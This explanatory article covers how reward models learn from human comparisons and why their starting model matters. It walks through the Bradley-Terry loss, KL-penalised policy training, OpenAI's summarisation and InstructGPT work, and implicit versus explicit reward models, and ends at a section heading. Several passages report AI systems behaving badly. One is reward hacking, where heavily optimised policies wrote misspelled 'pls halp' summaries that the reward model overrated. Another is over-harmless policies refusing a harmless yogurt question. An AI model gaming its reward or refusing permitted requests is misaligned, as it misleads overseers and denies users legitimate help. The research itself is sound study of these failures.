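# Why a reward model generalises from human comparisons, and how its starting model matters

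## What a reward model is, and why its generalisation needs explaining

A reward model is a language model retrained to return a number instead of text. The number scores how good a response to a given prompt is. To train the model, developers have people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Developers then use the scores to train or steer a second language model, the policy, which writes the responses that users read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first gained popularity through its use on Atari games and simulated robots (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024), and became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

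Human labelling is slow and expensive, so any set of comparisons covers a tiny part of what users will ask. Yet the reward model's scores are good enough to guide a policy on prompts that nobody labelled. Researchers are still studying why this works and how much it depends on the language model the reward model started from.

### From pretrained model to reward model

The process begins with a pretrained model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Such a model holds a lot of information but is poor at answering questions. In an example from The RLHF Book, an online textbook, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then runs on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar of 2009, much like the text of a scraped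 web page. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because the model was trained to match the statistics of text, while users want help with a particular task.

Supervised fine-tuning closes part of the gap. Developers continue the same next-token training on example prompts with good responses, and the resulting SFT model answers in the expected form. Some of its answers are still better than others, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for "better". Chaudhari and colleagues give humour as an example. But people can usually say which of two jokes is funnier, so developers sample several responses to each prompt and ask people to compare them.

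Developers usually build the reward model by copying the SFT model and changing its last layer. A language model turns its input text into a hidden representation, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and an output layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual change, which is to replace the output layer with a single linear layer that has one output. This layer, called the reward head, multiplies each number in the hidden representation by a weight and adds up the results. In the RLHF Book's sample code, the head uses the representation at the last token, by which point the network has processed the prompt and the whole response.

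Nearly all of a reward model's initial weights come from the starting model and encode whatever that model learned about text. The reward head is new and usually begins as small random numbers. For a hidden representation of 4,096 numbers, it adds about 4,096 weights to a network that may have billions. Training on comparisons then changes both the inherited weights and the head, unless the developers freeze some of the weights. Other designs don't need a reward head. An implicit reward model computes its score from a language model's log-probabilities, and a generative reward model writes its verdict as text.

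### How comparisons become scores

A comparison contains no score, only a choice. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one comparison that means making this loss small:

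loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Other gaps give the following values.

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted chance of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
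| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Once the model scores the preferred response 3 points above the other, widening the gap barely reduces the loss, so training adjusts the weights mostly in response to pairs that the model ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by a small margin.

Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss, so scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73% as 3 and 2. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a comparison share a prompt. A raw score of 3 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and the comparisons do not determine whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and recommends judging the result by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration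 and its downstream effects.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula follows if each response has a fixed underlying value and every judgement adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Annotators who disagree for lasting reasons, say because some want brevity and others want detail, do not fit this assumption, and the fitted score is then a compromise between them.

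### How the score trains a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For example, a policy might have only two possible responses to a prompt, a dull one with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, which the reward model scores 0 and 2. A single sample is the good response 10% of the time. With best-of-6, the system returns the good response whenever at least one of the six samples is good, which happens 47% of the time.

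Reinforcement learning builds the improvement into the policy's weights instead. Trainers sample responses, score them, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They also hold it near a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model it started as, so that it improves by the learned reward "without drifting too far", in the words of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The quantity to maximise is

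(average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, taken over responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. A larger β penalises this difference more strongly.

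This objective has an exact solution. For a response y with reward r(y), the quantity under the average is r(y) − β log[policy(y) / reference(y)], which equals −β log[policy(y) / (reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]. Divide the weights reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) by their sum Z, so that they become proper probabilities, and the objective turns into β log Z minus β times the divergence between the policy and those probabilities. A divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

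policy(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In the two-response case with β = 1, the dull response gets weight 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 and the good one 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. This raises the average reward from 0.2 to 0.9, with a divergence penalty of 0.41. A policy that always gave the good response would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, so its net score of −0.30 would be below the starting policy's 0.2. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty and raises the good response's probability to 86%. Real training only approximates the solution, because summing over every possible response to compute Z is infeasible.

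The comparisons leave undetermined any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, but this does no harm here because the constant cancels in Z, just as it did in the Bradley–Terry loss. Errors in the differences between rewards can have a large effect because the formula exponentiates the reward. If the reward model overrates a response by a few points, the policy can end up producing mostly that response, even if the reference model would seldom have written it.

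### Where developers still use learned reward models

Human comparisons no longer supply all the reward. If a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has tests, developers use that check. For open-ended tasks, they can also prompt a language model to grade responses against a written rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

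Microsoft AI (2026) combined all of these to train its MAI-Thinking-1 model for helpfulness and safety. Its reward model started from a post-trained version of the company's own base model and was then trained only on human preference data. It takes several responses side by side and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each as text, and the reward is the probability it assigns to a 5. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA routed each training sample to either a verifier or a reward model, and trained a specialist chat model mainly against a generative reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model that started from the developers' own SFT model and was fitted to preference pairs with a loss much like Bradley and Terry's.

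Reward models that output a plain score from a reward head have become less popular. NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps trained scoring models among its reward models because they are efficient and have low variance, but says that policies exploit them more easily. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest by using the policy network itself as the judge, and DeepSeek says the model's own reasoning is why it needed only a minimal set of human annotations. However, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a reward model with enough in-domain training data can be both more accurate and cheaper to run than a prompted judge.

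### Why so few comparisons should not be enough

A reward model can have far more weights than training comparisons, which looks wrong by the standards of ordinary statistics. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a reward model that ranks plans for undoing damage caused by a software agent. Its developers started from Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights. They had 1,130 human-labelled examples and held back a tenth of them, leaving more than half a million weights for every training comparison. Larger projects collect tens of thousands of comparisons, but they also use starting models with billions of weights.

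Each label also carries little information. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so 20,000 choices provide at most 2.5 kilobytes, and some of those choices are mistakes or matters of taste. The LLaMA models' vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Chaudhari et al.) allows more than 10^450 different sequences of 100 tokens, so the comparisons can cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. Without some assumption that relates responses to one another, a comparison between two of them gives no information about the others.

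Chaudhari and colleagues argue that an accurate reward model would need an impractical amount of feedback, and that a flexible network trained on very little will assign wrong values to inputs it has not seen. They also say that why RLHF succeeds "remains largely elusive". One possible explanation comes from their own Bayesian description of reward modelling, in which the plausibility of a reward model is the product of how well it explains the comparisons and how plausible it was beforehand. When there is little data, the result depends heavily on the second factor. They attribute this factor to regularisation, meaning anything in training that favours some solutions over others. The starting weights are an obvious candidate, since training begins from them and a short run on a small data set may not change them much.

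Xiao and Zhu argue in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026) that a network pretrained on plentiful unlabelled text needs far fewer labels for a new task. If a reward model's hidden representation already separates good responses from bad ones along some direction, training mostly has to find that direction. Fitting 4,096 head weights to 20,000 comparisons is then an ordinary statistical problem. It would be more surprising that the starting model had acquired such a representation before any training to judge responses. But the starting model may also represent length, confident tone or flattery along directions the head can easily use, and the head can learn one of those instead if it agrees with most of the human choices. We can't determine from the comparisons alone whether the head has learned quality or one of these other features.

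### Three things that "generalises" can mean

Benchmarks measure whether a reward model ranks new responses correctly. The original RewardBench gives the model a good and a bad response to the same prompt and counts how often the good one scores higher, so guessing would get 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the model must give its top score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing would get 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether all of them outscore the wrong ones by a sensible margin. The best model in the paper's table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking whether responses followed precise instructions.

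This kind of accuracy depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If one reward model scores the good response 0.1 above the bad one and another scores it 5 above, they are equally accurate. But in the two-response case above, with β = 1, the good response would end up with a probability of 0.11 under the first model and 0.94 under the second. The measured accuracy also applies only to texts like those in the test. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) found that ordinary scalar reward models tended to overfit their training data and do less well under distribution shift, that is, on data unlike their training data.

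A reward model must also stay correct on the new responses a policy produces under optimisation. This is harder because training itself shifts the distribution, moving the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. Overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when further training keeps raising the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a small example in which policies trained with heavy weight on harmlessness began to refuse harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but another reward model, kept out of training, gave them lower scores. Microsoft AI found a related weakness when it audited its policy's responses. Of those that broke its safety rules, 87.8% still received a score of 3 or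 more from the reward model. The company now gives any such response the minimum reward, whatever the reward model's score.

Generalisation can mean that the finished policy behaves well on new prompts, and the reward model is only one cause of that. The RLHF Book reports that RLHF carries over to new domains far better than supervised fine-tuning does, and suggests this is because RLHF evaluates whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. But a high benchmark score for the reward model does not guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that policies can turn out much worse when the policy and reward model come from different lineages, meaning different chains of checkpoints.

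The problem can also lie in the human choices. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 18,891 choices from 1,819 participants, who compared explanations meant to help people decide whether a human or an AI had written a text. A policy trained on the resulting reward often cited signs of human authorship in texts that an AI had written. Even a reward model that reproduced every choice could still lead to this behaviour, because participants picked the explanation they preferred, which may not be the one that would lead them to the right answer.

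## The first large experiments: summarisation and InstructGPT

In three papers published between September 2019 and March 2022, OpenAI researchers developed what became the usual way of turning a language model into a reward model. They mainly wanted to know whether human choices could improve a model's writing, first on story continuations and summaries, then on tasks from OpenAI's customers. They did not set out to study the starting model, so most of the evidence about it comes from side results and a remark in an appendix.

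### A random reward head on GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method, previously used on games and simulated robots, to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. They added a randomly initialised reward head to a copy of the model, which computed a score from the model's hidden representation of 1,280 numbers. They started from a language model because they thought a reward model needs to understand language.

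Labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The loss extended the Bradley–Terry formula to four options, so the predicted probability of a choice was the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. Training made a single pass through the labels to avoid overfitting. In some runs, the researchers kept collecting labels while the policy trained and retrained the reward model 19 times, starting each time from the original language model and a new random head.

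They also tried using one network both to write responses and to score them, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. This failed because they had at most 60,000 labels for scoring but 2 million sampled responses for training the policy, and keeping up performance on both tasks took so many passes over the labels that the reward model overfitted.

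For two tasks about style, 5,000 choices were enough. Labellers preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was happy text, and 86% when it was vivid description. Policies trained with 10,000 or 20,000 choices did about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues suggested, but did not test, an explanation based on the starting model. Radford and colleagues had found in 2017 that a model trained only to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If GPT-2 already represented happiness in text, the labels were needed only to pick out that feature.

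Summaries were harder. After training on 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. OpenAI's post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), explains that the researchers had asked labellers only to ensure accuracy. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a labeller can check them quickly. When picking the best of four responses, labellers agreed with researchers only about 40% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

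This makes the experiment a poor test of generalisation, because a reward model that had learned the labels perfectly would also have favoured copying. Ziegler and colleagues looked for signs that their reward model had learned more than a preference for copying. The trained policy rarely copied opening greetings such as "hi" or "hello", which would start a summary badly. But the original GPT-2 skipped them too, so the reward model may not have caused this behaviour.

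In one variation, the researchers changed the starting point by fine-tuning the policy on human-written summaries before training it with human choices. This policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. The labels in these runs came partly from judging the policy's own output, so changing the policy also changed the reward model's training data. The result shows that the starting point can strongly affect the finished policy, but it doesn't show whether the reward model had learned a different standard.

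### 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the quality of the labels. They sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, gave them detailed instructions and feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries. Some summaries were written by the posts' own authors, and others came from supervised models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained on earlier reward models.

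The main reward models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. Each started from an SFT model, a GPT-3-style model fine-tuned to write Reddit summaries. The researchers added a new reward head to each model and drew the head's initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden representation. For the larger model d is 4,096, so a typical initial weight has a magnitude of about 0.016.

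Scaling the weights this way keeps the first scores at a reasonable size. If the numbers in the hidden representation are typically around 1, adding up 4,096 of them, each multiplied by one of these random weights, gives a score that is also typically around 1. If each weight had a variance of 1 instead, the scores would typically be around 64, and large random gaps between them would dominate the loss at the start of training. The initial ranking is arbitrary in either case.

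Stiennon and colleagues found that the head's random initial weights still affected the outcome, as did the order of the data. They therefore trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. The accuracies they published are those of the best runs, and they did not report how much the runs varied.

To see how model size and the number of comparisons affect accuracy, they trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion weights, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, doubling model size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-weight model came close to the accuracy of a single human labeller.

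This is the strongest evidence in the three papers that the starting model matters, since the comparisons stayed the same while the model changed. But a larger model has usually learned more from pretraining and also has more capacity to fit the comparisons. To separate these two effects, the researchers would have needed to train a large reward model from random weights.

They did compare the reward model with the SFT model's own probabilities. On pairs of summaries written by the 6.7-billion-weight SFT model, the reward model of that size agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Choosing the summary to which the SFT model assigned the higher probability matched labellers only 54.3% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from length, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text, and this rule picked the shorter summary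 in nearly three-quarters of pairs. Still, the human comparisons added information that the SFT model's probabilities did not supply. The agreement figures don't show whether that information was already present in the SFT model's hidden representation, where a head could read it, or whether training created it by changing the inherited weights.

### Tests on news articles and edited summaries

About two-thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, so news was a real change of subject. Without any training on news, the 6.7-billion-weight reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost the same as the 66.9% agreement between labellers. The policy also transferred to news, where labellers gave its summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for an SFT model of the same size trained only on Reddit summaries and 5.40 for one trained on news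 summaries.

The agreement figure looks less impressive when compared with a rule that always chose the longer news summary, which agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time. (The paper's main text gives this number for the 1.3-billion-weight reward model, but the appendix table gives that model 64.8%.) Single labels are noisy, though. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the methods with the majority view of at least three labellers, the larger reward model agreed 80% of the time and the length rule 57.5%. Those figures have margins of 6 to 8 points, but they suggest that more than a preference for long summaries carried over to news.

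The researchers also had labellers improve existing summaries with minimal edits. One edit changed a summary to say that the writer still likes a girl, rather than that he doesn't. This raised the score by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that a labeller would prefer the corrected version. Across all the edits, the larger reward model scored the edited summary higher 83.7% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 85.6% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model favoured the edited version 89.2% of the time, close to the 88.6% for people. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model favoured the edited version only 66.0% of the time, against 76.2% for people. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, including 62.6% for the shortening edits.

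Other tests paired a summary with a deliberately worse one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the better version higher.

| Better version | Worse version | 1.3 billion weights | 6.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | People's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Post's own title | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
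| Post's own title | Same title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Both models were very good at detecting who did what to whom, which a simple measure such as length or word overlap would miss. The result in the last row looks like a shortcut. Much of the training data came from people asking for advice, where "What should I do?" is a natural ending, and the smaller model usually rewarded the question even on a forum for telling stories. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was much worse at penalising a repeated title, so a gain in average accuracy can hide a new weakness.

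Optimising strongly against a reward model exposed further weaknesses. Using an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to their preferences. The most heavily optimised policy reached a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-weight policy. It wrote long, misspelled summaries that repeated stock phrases such as "pls halp", though they still roughly conveyed the post's content.

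It is less clear whether the reward model fails on policies closer to the SFT model. It agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time on the SFT model's summaries and 62.3% of the time on the final policy's. But agreement between labellers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%. Two summaries from a well-trained policy can be hard to tell apart, so much of the drop may be due to harder comparisons rather than a failure of the reward model.

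### InstructGPT: many tasks, one reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests, producing policies called InstructGPT. The reward model learned from 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and the rest written by labellers. The prompts included stories, brainstorming, questions, rewriting and chat. The same 6-billion-weight reward model trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest policy's responses to those of the original GPT-3.

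For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. Four responses form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so the dataset had between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. These pairs overlap heavily, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could carry. Even if every prompt had nine responses, the rankings would hold no more than about 77 kilobytes.

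When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, this overlap made the reward model overfit within a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in as many as eight separate weight updates. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt at once. Even then, the model's performance on validation data quickly worsened with a second or third pass, although changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Evidently, a pretrained starting model does not prevent overfitting by itself, and the good results also depended on stopping early.

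To check whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers split their labellers into five groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five and using three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better. The drop of under 3 points for the left-out group suggests that most of what the reward model learned was common to the labellers. However, all the labellers had passed the same screening and followed instructions from the same researchers, so the test is weak evidence about people with different backgrounds or standards.

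The paper's best-known evidence of generalisation concerns code and languages other than English. At least 96% of the training data was in English, yet the 175-billion-weight policy could answer questions about code and write a story in French about a time-travelling frog. Ouyang and colleagues showed a few examples of these abilities, using prompts chosen to illustrate them, but did not measure them. They reported that the policy often replied in English to requests in other languages, and its sample answer about code was not quite correct.

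It is also unclear how much of this came from the reward model. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with careful prompting, and the policy was trained on human demonstrations before it was trained with the reward model. It might have learned to follow instructions in general at that earlier stage, and applied this to French and code. Measuring how well the reward model ranks French responses would have tested this more directly.

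Some of InstructGPT's mistakes may have come from its reward model generalising too broadly from the labellers' comparisons. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the policy replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general because labellers were told to reward humility about uncertain claims. The policy also went along with false premises, such as the idea that people should eat socks after meditating, which the researchers attributed to a lack of prompts with false premises in the training data.

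### What the reward models started from

The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model that started from the SFT model. According to the appendix, however, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-weight GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of reading comprehension and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues write that this was "mostly for historical reasons" and that they found "similar results when initializing the RM from the GPT-3 or SFT models".

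They give no figures with this remark, and don't say how many runs they compared or whether "similar" refers to the reward model's accuracy or to the policies trained with it. If seed effects were as large as in the summarisation work, comparing one run per starting model could easily miss a modest difference.

Even taken at face value, the remark covers only three starting models, all versions of GPT-3 that shared the knowledge and representations it gained in pretraining. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning GPT-3 before training it on human comparisons made little difference, but it didn't test a different pretrained model, or a model with no pretraining. It is therefore compatible with the later finding by Malik and colleagues that policies can perform worse when the reward model comes from a different lineage. Other developers have treated the choice of starting model as important.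 Meta, for example, started Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of its chat model so that both would have the same knowledge.

The training schedules give an indirect reason to expect the starting model to matter. Each project made one pass through its labels, so the number of weight updates was roughly the number of labels divided by the number in each batch.

| | GPT-2 summaries (2019) | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
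|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained GPT-2 | SFT model for summaries | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets |
| Human data | 60,000 choices among four | 64,832 comparisons | 33,207 ranked prompts |
| Processed per update | 32 | 64 | 64 prompts |
| Weight updates | about 1,900 | about 1,000 | about 520 |

The updates were also small. For the 6.7-billion-weight model in the 2020 work, the initial learning rate in reward training was one twenty-fourth of the maximum used in pretraining, which had covered 200 to 300 billion tokens. But small changes across billions of weights can together change the scores a lot, so we can't tell from the number of updates alone how much the reward model inherited from its starting model.

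Chaudhari and colleagues later stated that pretraining on large amounts of text is necessary for a good initial representation of language. This is very plausible, but OpenAI's researchers had assumed it from the start and built every reward model on that assumption. They also changed the starting model, the task, the labellers and the amount of data from one paper to the next, so comparing the papers can't separate the effects of these changes. A direct test would keep the human comparisons fixed and change only the starting model, as later researchers did with forty starting models.

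## Two kinds of reward model trained on the same data

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons and from the same starting model, changing only how the score is computed from the model. In one test, both kinds fitted the comparisons perfectly, but on reworded responses one was always right and the other almost always wrong.

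### One language model, two scores

If u is the list of weights in the reward head and h is the hidden representation, an explicit reward model scores a response y to a prompt x by their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries:

explicit score(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

An implicit reward model has no head. Its score is

implicit score(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The expression comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives r(y) = β log[policy(y) / reference(y)] + β log Z. The last term cancels whenever two responses share a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to train policies directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). A model trained this way is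 both a policy and an implicit reward model.

The implicit score measures the factor by which a response's probability has changed, not how large the probability is. With β = 0.1, a tenfold rise adds 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23 to the score, whether the probability goes from 1% to 10% or from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion.

Explicit and implicit reward models both minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, but several research groups have found that implicit models rank unseen responses less accurately, especially under distribution shift.

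### How one comparison changes the score of a new response

To find out why, Razin and colleagues worked out what a single training step does to the score of a response outside the training data. They assumed frozen hidden representations, so that only the reward head learns. For one comparison, the loss is −log σ(u · h(chosen) − u · h(rejected)). Its slope with respect to u is −g [h(chosen) − h(rejected)], where g = σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the head against this slope:

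new u = u + ηg [h(chosen) − h(rejected)].

The score of a new response is the inner product of u with h(new), so it changes by

change in score = ηg × (h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]).

The new response's reward rises if its representation has a larger inner product with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's. Its words affect the reward only through the representation, so the comparison can still raise the reward of a paraphrase that shares no words with the chosen response.

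These steps add up over a training run, so the final head is its random initial weights plus a weighted sum of all the differences between chosen and rejected representations. Every comparison therefore affects the score of almost every possible response, including ones nobody has written yet. Whether it moves the score in the right direction depends on the representation, which comes entirely from the starting model when the weights are frozen.

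Suppose the representation has only two numbers, the first high when a response answers the question and the second high when it dodges the question. The chosen response is at (0.9, 0.1) and the rejected one at (0.2, 0.8), so the difference is (0.7, −0.7). If the head starts at zero, the two scores are equal and g is 0.5, and a learning rate of 1 gives a step factor ηg of 0.5. A good paraphrase at (0.8, 0.2) has an inner product of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42 with the difference, so its score rises by 0.21. A bad answer at (0.1, 0.9) has an inner product of 0.07 − 0.63 = −0.56, so its score falls by 0.28.

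Suppose a third number records length, and it is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one. The difference becomes (0.7, −0.7, 0.5), and the same step also rewards length.

| New response | Representation | Change without the length number | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good paraphrase | (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Short bad answer | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | −0.28 | −0.18 |
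| Long bad answer | (0.1, 0.9, 1.4) | −0.28 | +0.07 |

A comparison that a good answer won has now raised the long bad answer's score. A second comparison in which the better response was shorter could correct this. With the two lengths swapped and the same step factor, it would lower the long bad answer's score by 0.63. But if better responses are usually longer in the training data, as often happens, the head will learn to reward both quality and length.

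### Why the implicit score depends on shared words

An implicit reward model learns by changing the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose every response is one word, and for some prompt the starting model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each, and "no" and "never" 0.1 each. To compute these probabilities, a language model gives each word a raw score, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total. With a frozen representation, training on a comparison where "yes" was preferred to "no" raises the logit of "yes", lowers the logit of "no" by the same amount, and leaves the other two logits unchanged. But the probabilities must still add up to 1. If the two logits move by 0.1, the total of the exponentiated logits grows by about 3%, and the log-probabilities change as follows.

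| Word | In the comparison? | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | chosen | +0.07 |
| sure | no | −0.03 |
| never | no | −0.03 |
| no | rejected | −0.13 |

"Sure" means nearly the same as "yes" here, but it loses exactly as much as "never". The comparison has taught the model only about two words, not about agreement in general. An explicit reward model scores a response after processing it, when "yes" and "sure" may have similar representations.

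For longer responses, Razin and colleagues showed that the change in the implicit score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the inner product of the two contexts (the representations of the text before each token) by this coefficient:

coefficient = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − p(new token in the training context) − p(training token in the new context) + overlap.

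The overlap is the inner product of the two next-token distributions. In the one-word example the contexts are identical and the overlap is 0.34, so the coefficient is 0.54 for "yes" paired with itself and −0.46 for "sure" paired with "yes". The coefficient is always positive for matching tokens. It tends to be negative for different tokens when each would have been likely in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms. When training raises the score of a chosen response or lowers the score of a rejected one, it can therefore move the score of a paraphrase in the opposite direction.

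### A theorem about words missing from the training data

Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified case. They assumed frozen hidden representations, training responses of one token each, a small enough learning rate, and comparisons that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. The test responses are also single tokens that never appear as responses in training.

Under these conditions, gradient descent brings both models' training loss towards zero. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% however long training runs, because the weights for an unseen token never change and the two scores in each pair remain tied. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that a particular head u* ranks correctly.

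This u* is the shortest list of weights that puts every chosen response at least 1 point above its rejected partner:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to u · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)] ≥ 1 for every comparison.

Many heads can fit the same comparisons, but gradient descent turns the head toward one particular direction, as Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 for logistic regression. This is called the max-margin direction because, among heads of a given length, the one pointing this way has the largest gap on the comparison where its gap is smallest. In the two-number example, the weights (1.43, 0) and (0.71, −0.71) both produce a gap of 1. The second list is shorter, with a length of 1.01 against 1.43, so gradient descent turns the head toward its direction.

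The theorem does not guarantee that u* works well on new pairs. If the starting model's representation puts a paraphrase of a good answer near the bad ones, the explicit model can rank it wrongly too. Ordinary training is also far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Developers often stop after one pass through the data, well before the loss nears zero, and human choices contradict one another often enough that a linear head is unlikely to fit them all.

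### Agreement in new words, and chat responses reworded

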